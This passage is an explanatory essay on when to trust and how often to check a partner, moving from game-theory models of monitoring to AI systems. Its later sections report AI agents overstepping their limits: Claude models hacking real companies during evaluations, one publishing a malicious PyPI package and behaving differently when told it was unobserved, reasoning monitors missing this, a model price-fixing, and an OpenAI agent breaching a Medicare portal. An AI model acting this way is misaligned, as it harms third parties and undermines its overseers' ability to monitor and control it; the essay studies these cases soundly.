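The less sure Ann is of Ben, the more her display of trust has to increase his reliability. It also has to offset the extra $50 of temptation that comes with the full payment. If he is a stranger and she is 70% sure of him, she should split the payment, because the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the rise of more than nine points that she would need. If she is 90% sure of him, a rise of three points may be enough, and she might reasonably pay in full if she can afford the loss and he seems to value her opinion.

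She should therefore start with precautions that don't burden an honest partner, such as holding back the $40 Ben doesn't need for his costs, or keeping a key the job doesn't require. She should add any others that cost less than the average loss they prevent, and insist on protection at any cost if the loss would ruin her. But she should let Ben decide how to do the repair, because she is paying for his judgment and can't check most of it anyway. Leaving those decisions to him is also the best way to show trust, if she wants to.

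Ann's precautions may be backfiring if Ben's work gets worse in ways her terms don't cover. He might do exactly what they list and stop mentioning leaks he notices elsewhere, or keep doing good work on the parts Ann inspects while getting careless with the rest. The precautions may also be backfiring if repairmen with plenty of customers turn down her terms and only those with none accept. Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. For example, good repairmen may turn her down because they are busy. Ann can find out more by dropping one precaution on a job where a bad result would do little harm, telling Ben she is doing so, and comparing the result with his earlier work.

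## Deciding how often to check a partner over time

If Ann expects to need Ben again, he could lose her later jobs by cheating. That can keep him honest without a deposit or a contract, but only if she finds out about the cheating. Checking takes time and money, so she has to decide how often to do it.

### How much future work is enough

Suppose that after each job there is a chance w that Ann will need another, and that she never hires Ben again if he cheats. If he stays honest, he can expect 1/(1 − w) jobs, including this one, at $40 each. If he cheats, he gets $100 and no more work.

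```
  keep faith     >=  cheat once
$40 / (1 - w)    >=  $100
       w         >=  60%
```

If the chance of another job is 60%, Ben expects two and a half jobs, worth exactly $100 to him. Economists call the influence of future jobs on present behavior "the shadow of the future." It is weaker if Ben is impatient. If he values next month's money 10% less than this month's, the chance of another job has to be at least 67%. The influence disappears on any job he knows is the last.

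The best-known strategy for repeated dealings is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The player therefore answers cheating at once and goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Tit-for-tat assumes that each player knows, without having to check, what the other did last time. That was true in Axelrod's tournaments, and it is true if Ben disappears with $100, but someone has to inspect a valve to find out that it was reused.

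Suppose the jobs are now monthly maintenance at an empty cottage two hours away, at the same prices as before. Ann can learn whether Ben did the work only by driving there before the next job, which costs her $30 in petrol and time. If she goes every month, she spends half of her $60 gain on checking. If she never goes, Ben can take $100 a month without doing the work.

She could instead check a share c of the jobs, chosen at random, and dismiss him the first time she finds the work undone. A Ben who always cheats then keeps his position from one month to the next with probability w(1 − c), and honesty pays him at least as well if

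```
$40 / (1 - w)    >=  $100 / (1 - w(1 - c))
       c         >=  1.5 x (1 - w) / w
```

| Chance of another job | Share of jobs Ann must check |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 98% | 3% |

With a 90% chance of another job, Ann can check one month in six on average, which costs her $5 a month instead of $30. The months have to be unpredictable, because if she drives out exactly every sixth month, Ben needs to work only in those months. She should also check somewhat more often than the minimum in the table, because Ben's behaviour depends on his own guesses about w and c, and he may guess too low.

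### Trust as reduced checking

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model this problem by treating trust as a shortcut. A player who has seen enough good conduct no longer checks every time, which saves effort. This is narrower than trust in the sense of going first. If Ann paid Ben in advance every month but still inspected every job, she would be cooperating without trusting him in the model's sense. The philosopher Jon Elster combines the two ideas. He holds that to trust is to enter into a dealing with someone and then not monitor them, as Goeschl and Jarke (2014) report in *Trust, but verify?*.

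In the model, two players play an average of 50 rounds. In each round, either can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. If both do so, each gains 1 (R, the reward). If only one does, that player loses 1 (S) and the other gains 2 (T, the temptation payoff). If neither does, both get 0 (P). Either player can cheat in this game, a prisoner's dilemma, whereas with Ann and Ben, only Ben can. A player gives up ε points (0.25 in the standard case) for each round in which they check what the other did.

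A player's trust level is the number of cooperative acts she has found minus the number of uncooperative ones. The trust threshold, θ, is the level at which she stops checking every round. After that she checks with probability p. The standard values are θ = 3 and p = 25%, and the players choose among five strategies:

| Strategy | What the player does | When the player pays to check |
|---|---|---|
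| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | Never |
| Always cheat | Cheats every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates, then copies the other's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat up to the threshold, then cooperates | Every round, then with probability p |
| Exploiter | Cooperates up to the threshold, then cheats | Every round, then never |

If a trusting cooperator finds that her partner has cheated, she goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

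The exploiter is the most dangerous partner for her, because he behaves perfectly for as long as she is watching closely. After three rounds of good faith she relaxes, and 47 rounds remain. The number of rounds in which he can expect to cheat her, including the one in which she finds out, is

```
(1 - (1 - p)^47) / p
```

He gains 2 points in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards, while a faithful partner who never checks gains 1 point in each of the 47 rounds.

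| Checking rate after trust | Rounds of cheating | Exploiter's gain | Cost of checking a faithful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 1 | 2 | 11.75 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 21 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 31 | 61 | 0.2 |
| Never | 47 | 94 | 0 |

Checking in a quarter of the rounds saves her three quarters of the effort of checking every round, and still leaves the exploiter far worse off than a faithful partner. Cheating is better for him only if his gain exceeds 47, which happens when p, the probability of a check in each round, falls below about 3.4%, or one check every 29 rounds.

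Raising the threshold gives her much less protection. Like a small first job, it screens out impatient cheats but not patient ones. An exploiter who knows the threshold waits until it is met, earning as much as an honest partner in the meantime. The checking she keeps up afterwards limits her loss to him.

Regular checks don't stop a partner from cheating if he knows when the relationship will end. If he knows that it will last exactly 50 rounds and the other player checks a quarter of the time, his best plan is to cooperate until the last three rounds and then cheat. More checking can't prevent him from cheating in the last round, because he has no later rounds to lose. If Ann has told Ben that she is selling the cottage, she should hold back part of the final payment instead of driving out to check more often.

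### Choosing a checking rate

How often a truster should check depends on how many exploiters she expects to meet. Suppose one partner in ten is an exploiter and she leaves as soon as she catches one. Checking more often lowers her payoff with the nine faithful partners but gives the tenth less time to cheat her. With the values above, she loses least overall if she checks about one round in ten. If four partners in ten were exploiters, she should check about one round in four, which is close to the standard rate in the model.

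The best rate of checking changes proportionally less than the cost of a check. If each check became four times as expensive, she should make about half as many.

If only one partner in a hundred is an exploiter, a truster does best never to check. She then loses an average of 0.47 points per relationship, compared with about 0.68 if she checks 4% of the time. But this is true only while other people's checking, or partners' own honesty, keeps exploiters rare. If no truster checks, an exploiter can earn twice as much as a faithful partner.

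The model also understates the value of leaving a partner who cheats. Its trusting cooperator stays with a partner she has caught cheating and checks him in every remaining round. At the standard values, she loses 4 points to the exploiter's cheating and another 10.75 to checking him after she has stopped cooperating. Ann can avoid the second loss by hiring somebody else.

### When trust spreads

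Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the mix of partners changes over time. This differs from finding the best reply to a known mix. In a population of 100, a player compares his average payoff with someone else's and is more likely to copy a higher earner. In the standard case, he copies someone who earns one point more per round 52.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% for someone who earns the same. Occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the whole population spends using each strategy.

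Han and colleagues found that trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost between 0 and about 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free, but it declined quickly as the cost rose. Over 50 rounds with a faithful partner, a tit-for-tat player spends 12.5 points on checks, while a trusting cooperator spends 3.7. When checks were expensive, most of the population always cheated, but there was still more cooperation than in a population without the two trust-based strategies.

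Trusting cooperators did best when they checked at an intermediate rate. Checking too often lost them much of the effort saved by trusting, while checking too rarely let tit-for-tat take over when checks took little effort, exploiters when they took a moderate amount, and constant cheats when they took a lot.

Careless trust could also reduce cooperation in the whole population when checks took little effort but trusting cooperators seldom made them. Exploiters then took advantage of these cooperators and multiplied, whereas a population that had only tit-for-tat to rely on would have caught them. Trust was useful because it saved the effort of checking, so it offered little benefit when checking was easy.

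The researchers also varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs while leaving the cost of a check unchanged. In short relationships of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were very low, checking cost too much relative to the value of cooperation, and constant cheating was most common. When payoffs were 1,000 times the standard values, exploiters dominated.

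That last result arises because trust can't get started among exploiters, even though an exploiter who meets a trusting cooperator earns less over 20 rounds (about 11 points) than a faithful partner does (20 points). Two exploiters earn 3 points each from their opening rounds, while a trusting cooperator who meets an exploiter ends up with about −1. If we leave aside the cost of checks, trusting cooperators in 20-round relationships do better than exploiters only once they make up about 31% of the population. At low stakes people copy each other almost at random, so a small group can grow that large by luck. At very high stakes they nearly always copy the higher earner, and the group dies out. In 50-round relationships the group needs to reach only about 9%, because two trusting cooperators gain much more from each other. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that longer relationships let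 trust survive at higher stakes.

For this reason, a few good months of regular maintenance justify Ann making fewer trips to the cottage, but not paying Ben in advance for a large one-off job like a new roof.

All these results held when Han and colleagues raised the threshold from 3 to 5 or 10. The model assumes that every player has the same fixed threshold and that exploiters know it, which the researchers describe as the worst case for trust. A real cheat has to guess the threshold. If he expects Ann to relax after three jobs and she relaxes after ten, she catches him on the fourth, so she should avoid telling Ben when she has stopped inspecting every job. The model also assumes that a check always gives the right answer, but someone who knows little about boilers could misjudge the work.

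### Less temptation, and honest mistakes

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to games with less reason to cheat, including the stag hunt, in which nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates. Another is the snowdrift game, in which snow blocks the road for two drivers. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

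Trusting cooperators were common in all three games, but they raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to cheat was high. They made little difference in the stag hunt. Players who check help start cooperation there, but once it is established, people who always cooperate do just as well without the effort of checking. So if Ben has nothing to gain by skipping a job, Ann shouldn't put much effort into finding out whether he did it, except to see whether he is competent.

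This changes when players make mistakes, which Perret and colleagues modelled by having players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns cheating until another mistake interrupts them. Each then averages half a point a round instead of one.

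A trusting cooperator avoids many of these feuds because she misses most of her partner's mistakes. If her partner makes a mistake in 2% of rounds and she checks a quarter of all rounds, she has a 21% chance of noticing one over 47 rounds, compared with 61% if she checks every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the option of trusting raised cooperation most when players made mistakes 2% to 3% of the time. It also raised cooperation in the stag hunt, but only when players made mistakes. As mistakes increased, however, trusting cooperators became less common and constant cheats more common.

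How often a truster should check a partner depends on how tempted the partner is to cheat. When Perret and colleagues lowered the checking rate from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How people check, and how partners respond

People behave somewhat like the trusting cooperator. Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people in Heidelberg play a trust game in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. If the truster declined to trust, both players got 15 tokens. If she trusted, a faithful partner left her with 30 and took 25, while a cheat left her with 5 and took 50. Some trusters learned the result automatically. Others had to request it, either for free or at a cost of 5 tokens, a third of what they gained by trusting a faithful partner. Partners never learned whether the truster had checked.

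When checking was free, trusters checked all 233 times they trusted. When it cost 5 tokens, they checked 47% of the time, mostly in the early rounds, and by the second half most trusted without checking. They checked less only if they had found the partner trustworthy at the start. They trusted about as often as people who saw every result, and their pairs earned about as much in total.

The trusters, however, got a smaller share of the joint earnings. Partners expected the checks to become rarer, and some took advantage. With costly checks, the trusters' share was 47% in the first six rounds and 39% in the last six, falling to 27% in round 11. In the other versions they kept about 45% in the second half. Goeschl and Jarke point out that a partner has more to gain from escaping checks than from merely being trusted, because he can cheat repeatedly after the truster stops looking, but only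 once if she sees everything.

*Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017), the published version, added a condition in which trusters could not check at all. Pairs in that condition still achieved almost half of the possible joint gain, but a truster who can't check has no way to tell which partners are honest.

The timing of a check affects what a truster can learn from it. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) ran repeated trust games in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*. Partners behaved well in rounds they knew in advance the truster would see, and exploited her in rounds they knew she would not. Trusters did not foresee this. They took the good behaviour they saw as a sign of their partners' character, and then trusted them in rounds they could not see.

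If Ann tells Ben that she'll visit in May, he will do the May job whether he is honest or not. Finding it done should hardly change her opinion of him or count towards her trust threshold. Only a check he couldn't foresee shows how he behaves in the other months.

Earlier research had suggested that people would be more sceptical than this. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland in which supervisors put more trust in the subordinate they had watched less, although both had done similar work. Among other differences between the experiments, Strickland's supervisors compared two fictitious workers, and the contrast may have reminded them that watching changes behaviour. Ann has only Ben to judge and could easily forget this.

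Checking may also change how Ben feels about Ann. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) note in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* that a partner who learns of elaborate inquiries might take offence and return less, or might return more because he concludes that the truster would react badly to betrayal. Ann avoids either reaction if Ben doesn't know which months she checks. He should still know that she checks, because a check he never suspects can't deter him from cheating, even if it catches him.

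Experience can change how people check as well as how often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use Claude Code, a program that writes and edits software. New users tend to approve each action before the program takes it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rises with experience, but users also interrupt the program more often while it is working, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users therefore seem to replace routine approval with stepping in when something looks wrong. Growing trust is only part of the explanation, because experienced users may also be setting harder tasks and the program improved over the period.

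### Relying on other people's checks

Ann might skip the drive if Ben's other customers inspect his work. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when many trusters are tempted to leave the checking to others. The trusters are users of AI systems, and their partners are developers who can save money by making an unsafe product. In the main simulations, the fine for an unsafe product is smaller than the saving, so only the loss of users can deter developers from making one.

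When checking took little effort, enough users kept doing it and developers came to offer safe products. When it took moderate effort, the population cycled. Once most products were safe, users who never checked did best and became more common. Unsafe developers then profited from them, careful users returned, and the products became safe again. When checking took a lot of effort, most users stopped doing it, developers turned to unsafe products, and users eventually abandoned them.

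The same could happen among Ben's customers if they all rely on one another, as Madoff's clients may have done. Ann can ask each of them when they last inspected a job. They could also share the work. At Ann's prices, one random inspection a month among ten customers would cost each of them $3. This protects all ten only if they tell one another what they find and all stop hiring Ben if he cheats.

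### After finding a breach

Suppose Ann drives to the cottage and finds the month's work undone. Ben says that he mixed up the dates. Before she replies, she should estimate how likely that is. If an honest Ben misses 5% of jobs by mistake, a cheat skips half of them, and she was 90% sure of him before, then:

| What Ann finds | Chance that Ben is honest |
|---|---|
| One missed job | 47% |
| One missed job, then three completed ones | 86% |
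| Two missed jobs in two checks | 8% |

After one missed job, she sees close to even odds that Ben is cheating, so further checks are far more useful to her now than they were a week ago. Checks on earlier months are the most useful, because Ben can't go back and do those jobs. Receipts for materials or a neighbour's memory may settle the matter. She would learn less from checking only later months, because Ben knows she is watching and would do the work even if he were a cheat.

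The direction of the errors is another clue. A careless person's mistakes should sometimes hurt them, for example when they forget to send a bill or do a job twice. If every mistake leaves Ben better off, carelessness is a poor explanation. It counts in his favour if he reported the missed job before she found it.

Game theorists have proposed more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat to deal with mistakes. In tit-for-two-tats, a player retaliates only after two uncooperative moves in a row. This ends most feuds, but a partner who understands the rule can cheat in every second round and average 1.5 points instead of 1. Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in the early 1990s, avoids this by forgiving at random, so the partner can't count on being forgiven. In Han and colleagues' game, a player gains 1 point by cheating once and loses 2 by cooperating through one round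 of retaliation. A truster who sees every move can therefore forgive up to half of all breaches without making cheating profitable.

A truster who checks less often can forgive a smaller share of breaches. In Ann's case, with a 90% chance of another job, the chance that cheating ends the relationship must be at least 17%. That chance is the share of jobs she checks multiplied by the share of breaches she doesn't forgive. If she checks half the jobs, she can forgive two breaches in three. If she checks only one in six, she can't forgive any.

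Asking Ben to do the missed job later is sensible, but it doesn't deter cheating. If she catches him and he does the work, he ends up with the same $40 as if he had done it on time. If she doesn't catch him, he keeps $100. And if he cheats every month and she checks 25% of the time, he will have cheated four times, on average, by the time she catches him. To be deterred, he has to lose something more when he is caught, such as being paid in advance.

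### Regaining trust

Perret and colleagues model a trusting cooperator that never relaxes its checks again after discovering cheating. They list this as a limitation, since people do rebuild trust. They suggest that letting trust recover could produce more cooperation but also more exploitation, though exploiters might not profit because they would have to behave well for a long time before each new chance to cheat.

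A long probation doesn't deter them by itself, though. While the truster checks every round, a cheat who behaves well earns 1 point a round, the same as a faithful partner. He then gains an extra point for every round in which he cheats, so he still comes out ahead. To remove that gain, the truster must make him cooperate for some rounds without cooperating herself before she takes him back. He earns 2 points fewer in each of these penalty rounds than in normal dealings. The less often she checks, the more penalty rounds she should require, because he cheats for longer before she notices. If she checks a quarter of the time, he cheats for about four rounds, and she needs more than two penalty rounds to remove his gain. If she checks 4% of the time, she needs 13.

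In Bashir and colleagues' model, trusters can regain confidence, but each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. No developer can reform, or behave well only until users stop checking, so we can't tell from the model whether a second chance is wise.

Most of the experimental evidence is about whether people trust a partner again after being let down. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, in *Promises and Lies* (2006), had people play a repeated trust game with a partner who at first returned nothing. Trust recovered after a run of good behaviour, and recovered faster if the partner promised to change. When the partner had also lied about what he would do, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour.

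Whether a partner should apologize or deny wrongdoing seems to depend on what he is accused of. Peter Kim and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), showed people a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial if the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better if it was of dishonesty. An apology for a mistake suggests that the person will take more care, whereas an apology for a theft confirms that he is willing to steal. Kim and colleagues also found that an apology did better if later evidence showed guilt, and a denial if it showed innocence.

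These findings describe how trusters react, which is not always how they should. A practised cheat can apologise convincingly, and he has every reason to call a theft a mistake. If Ann believes that Ben mixed up the dates, she can keep him on and return to checking every month for a while. If she thinks he probably stole from her but still wants his work, she should pay him only after each job until he has given up more than he is likely to have taken. Paying afterwards also lets her keep using him while she decides, because he can't take her money without doing the work if she checks it before she pays.

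## Identifying whom one trusts when the partner is an automated system

When Ann finds a month's work undone at the cottage, she knows that Ben skipped it, though she may not know why. When she relies on software, she may not even know who caused a problem. Suppose she needs a new boiler valve and asks the shopping assistant on a shop's website for the cheapest one that fits. It recommends a $90 valve, and she buys it. Later she learns that the shop also had a $60 valve that would have worked just as well. The cause could lie with the assistant, the shop that set it up, or the AI company whose model the shop rents.

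### Failure, self-interest or an unwanted aim

The assistant may simply have failed, for example by misreading the boiler's model number. Or the shop may have told it to favour the parts with the highest profit margin, in which case the shop cheated Ann and the assistant was only its tool. The assistant may also have pursued an aim that neither Ann nor the shop wanted. If its developers trained it to close as many sales as possible, it might have learned to tell customers that a part was about to sell out when it wasn't, and the shop would lose those customers once they found out.

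The direction of the errors is a clue, as it was with Ben. Suppose Ann has bought ten parts, each time choosing between two that looked equally good to her, and the assistant recommended the more expensive one at least nine times. An assistant that chose at random would do this only about 1% of the time, so an innocent mix-up is unlikely. But the more expensive parts may have been better in ways Ann can't see, and a high price doesn't always mean a high margin.

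Even a clear bias towards the shop's profits doesn't prove that the shop asked for it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing during a business evaluation and rationalised it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A firm that used such a system could profit from a wrong it never ordered. The shop's instructions to the assistant, its deals with suppliers, or what it did after the first complaints would be better evidence. Someone with access to the system could also swap the margins on the two valves and see whether the recommendation changes.

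| What went wrong | Evidence for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The system failed | Errors in all directions, some of them costly to the company; the errors stop when someone corrects the information | Repair, a refund, a check by other means |
| The company served itself | Errors that favour the company and follow its margins; instructions or contracts that explain them | Penalties, disclosure of commissions, a seller with less to gain |
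| The system pursued an unwanted aim | Persistent steps towards a goal, around obstacles, even at the company's expense | Retraining, less access, withdrawal |

A company can turn a failure into cheating by knowingly leaving it unfixed. If a shop learns in March that its automated assistant overcharges people and does nothing, the overcharging in June is the shop's choice. Finding out when the company knew therefore helps to distinguish a failure from cheating.

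### Claude models that attacked real companies

Telling a mistake from an unwanted aim can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside firm had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration in it had left the internet open.

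Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. To test this, the researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

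Mythos 5 responded differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic also regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Ann would make the same error if she took Ben's word that he had mixed up the dates.

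Anthropic trusted the test environment to keep the models off the internet, and it trusted the models to stay within the exercise while running them without their usual safeguards against hacking. The environment failed to keep them offline, apparently to nobody's benefit. The models then did something Anthropic didn't want, though they were pursuing a task it had given them. Nobody cheated in the way Ben would by keeping $100. Mythos 5 comes closest, because it discounted evidence that should have stopped it.

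The organisations the models attacked had not chosen to trust Anthropic or Claude with anything. Unlike Ann, who decides for herself whether to risk her $100, they bore a risk that someone else had taken. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will run tests that are too dangerous once other people's losses are counted.

Closing off the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. In a simulation of Mythos 5's PyPI incident, Anthropic found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that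 the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

These judgments come from the company that built the models. It judged them more harshly in its second account than in its first, which counts in its favour, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Can a machine betray anyone?

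Ann may feel that the assistant itself has let her down. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) implies that this feeling is misplaced. Ryan argues that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems have no feelings towards anyone and can't bear responsibility for what they do. He also worries that calling a system trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

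The philosopher Karen Jones proposed a slightly different criterion in 1996. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that one can trust only things that have wills, which rules out machinery. But she counted firms and government bodies as having wills, and she allowed for artificial agents too. On her view, Ann can trust the shop, but she can trust the assistant only if it is an agent rather than a piece of machinery, and Jones's criterion doesn't determine which it is.

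C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), thinks that trust doesn't require a partner with a will. On his account, trusting something means relying on it while setting aside the question of whether it will fail. A climber trusts her rope this way, and couldn't climb if she reconsidered it at every move. Nguyen argues that people can feel betrayed by objects they trust because they have built those objects into the way they act and think. His account resembles the idea of trust as reduced checking. It describes the truster's state of mind very well, but a rope can't wrong anyone, so a critic can accept the description and still say that the feeling of betrayal is out of place.

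In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues say that a user trusts an AI system when the user believes it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable if it doesn't. A contract is a particular way of behaving, and it is often implicit. Ann might expect the assistant to recommend parts that fit, to recommend the cheapest, or to keep her address private, and she could be right about one and wrong about the others. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness. If Ann trusts the assistant because of its friendly tone, and would go on trusting it after it got worse, her trust is unwarranted even while the assistant works well.

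Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other will come through, and affective trust, which adds the belief that the other ought to come through and will do so for that reason. Nobody doubts that Ann can have predictive trust in software, but people disagree about whether anything more than that makes sense.

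The answer matters in the decision if Ann counts betrayal as a cost. Suppose a service run by software offers her the same terms as Ben, and being cheated would distress her as much as losing another $80. With Ben, that raised her break-even probability from 62.5% to 75%. Now suppose she thinks that only a third of the bad outcomes would come from the company cheating her, and the rest from faults in the software. If she accepts Ryan's view and doesn't mind a fault more than any other bad luck, the distress adds a third of $80 on average:

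```
          L + (share x c)         $100 + $26.67
 q*  =  -------------------   =   -------------   =  68%
        G + L + (share x c)          $186.67
```

If she would feel just as betrayed by the software, she is back at 75%. Experiments are needed to find out how people feel about machine partners.

The dispute also affects how she should try to get good behaviour. Showing Ben that she trusts him might make him more reliable if he values her good opinion. She has no reason to expect this to work on the assistant, though it might work on the shopkeeper.

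But the dispute doesn't change the $100 she could lose or her chance of losing it. To estimate that chance, she needs to know whether the software is more like an alarm clock or more like Ben, and it can resemble Ben without having goodwill or malice. Anthropic reports that when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its PyPI incident, it acknowledged possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. A long run of good results from a system whose behavior can depend on who it is told will see it is therefore weaker evidence than the same run from a clock.

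### Pressure on firms and changes to systems

Blame, shame and the loss of future business deter people and firms, who can foresee these consequences and want to avoid them. If Ann stops using the assistant, the shop loses sales, but the assistant behaves as before. To change its behaviour, someone has to redesign it, restrict what it can access or withdraw it. Liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm, gives the company a reason to do so.

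In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling fits Katherine Hawley's account of trust as counting on someone to meet a commitment. The airline made the commitment by putting the chatbot on its website to answer customers, since the chatbot itself can't owe the passenger anything.

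But few customers will go to a tribunal over $30. If the shop overcharges 100,000 people by that amount, it makes $3 million. By the same rule as with Ben, a regulator with a 10% chance of catching it would need to set a penalty above $30 million to remove the temptation.

The company is tempted to save money on preventing failures and unwanted aims. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 30% to 5%. It prevents $250,000 of harm on average, so it is worth having. But a company that considers only its own costs won't install it unless it expects to pay for more than 80% of the damage. If the victims bear half, the safeguard saves the company just $125,000.

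Copies of one program also tend to fail together, unlike a group of repairmen. If ten repairmen each have an independent 5% chance of botching a job, the chance that all ten do so is negligible. If ten copies of a program each have the same 5% chance but share a fault, the chance that all ten fail can be as high as 5%. The average number of botched jobs is the same, but someone who could survive one failure may not survive ten at once. In one of the Claude incidents, four runs of Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company.

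Some of the usual precautions work less well when the partner is an automated system. Two independent inspectors who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1%, but two copies of the same program may both miss the full 10%. Similarly, a customer who leaves a shop because its automated assistant gave bad advice gains little if the next shop uses the same model. Even a different program can fail as a check if it relies on the partner's own account. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

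Copies don't always act alike. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued, so one reassuring run is weak evidence about the next. But a company that finds a remedy can apply it to every copy, which isn't possible with repairmen.

### The Medicare breach

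In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

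OpenAI had trusted the agent with a research task and access to live websites. The government had not trusted the agent with anything and was relying on the portal's defences, which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared to a fence that was not particularly high. The agent seems to have had an unwanted aim, or at least to have pursued an ordinary one in an unwanted way. It worked around an obstacle, and the result embarrassed OpenAI. The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Marles agreed that nobody had asked for the break-in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, assumed that OpenAI had commercial reasons for the research, but that does not mean it wanted an agent to hack a government.

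OpenAI caused the delay in telling the government. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, but OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government also caused some of the delay.

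The delay may have been cheating, since a company has an obvious interest in keeping such an incident quiet and an email to a public inbox is unlikely to attract much attention. But the email did say that an OpenAI model had got into the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Poor organisation could explain the delay as well as self-interest could. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate, but called OpenAI's engagement since then constructive. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. A late report would then be a breach whatever the company's motive.

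Shame visibly affected the company. Within days of Albanese's public criticism, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for how the company had handled it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. An apology may mean that the company will report sooner next time, but it doesn't make the agent any less likely to gain unauthorised access again.

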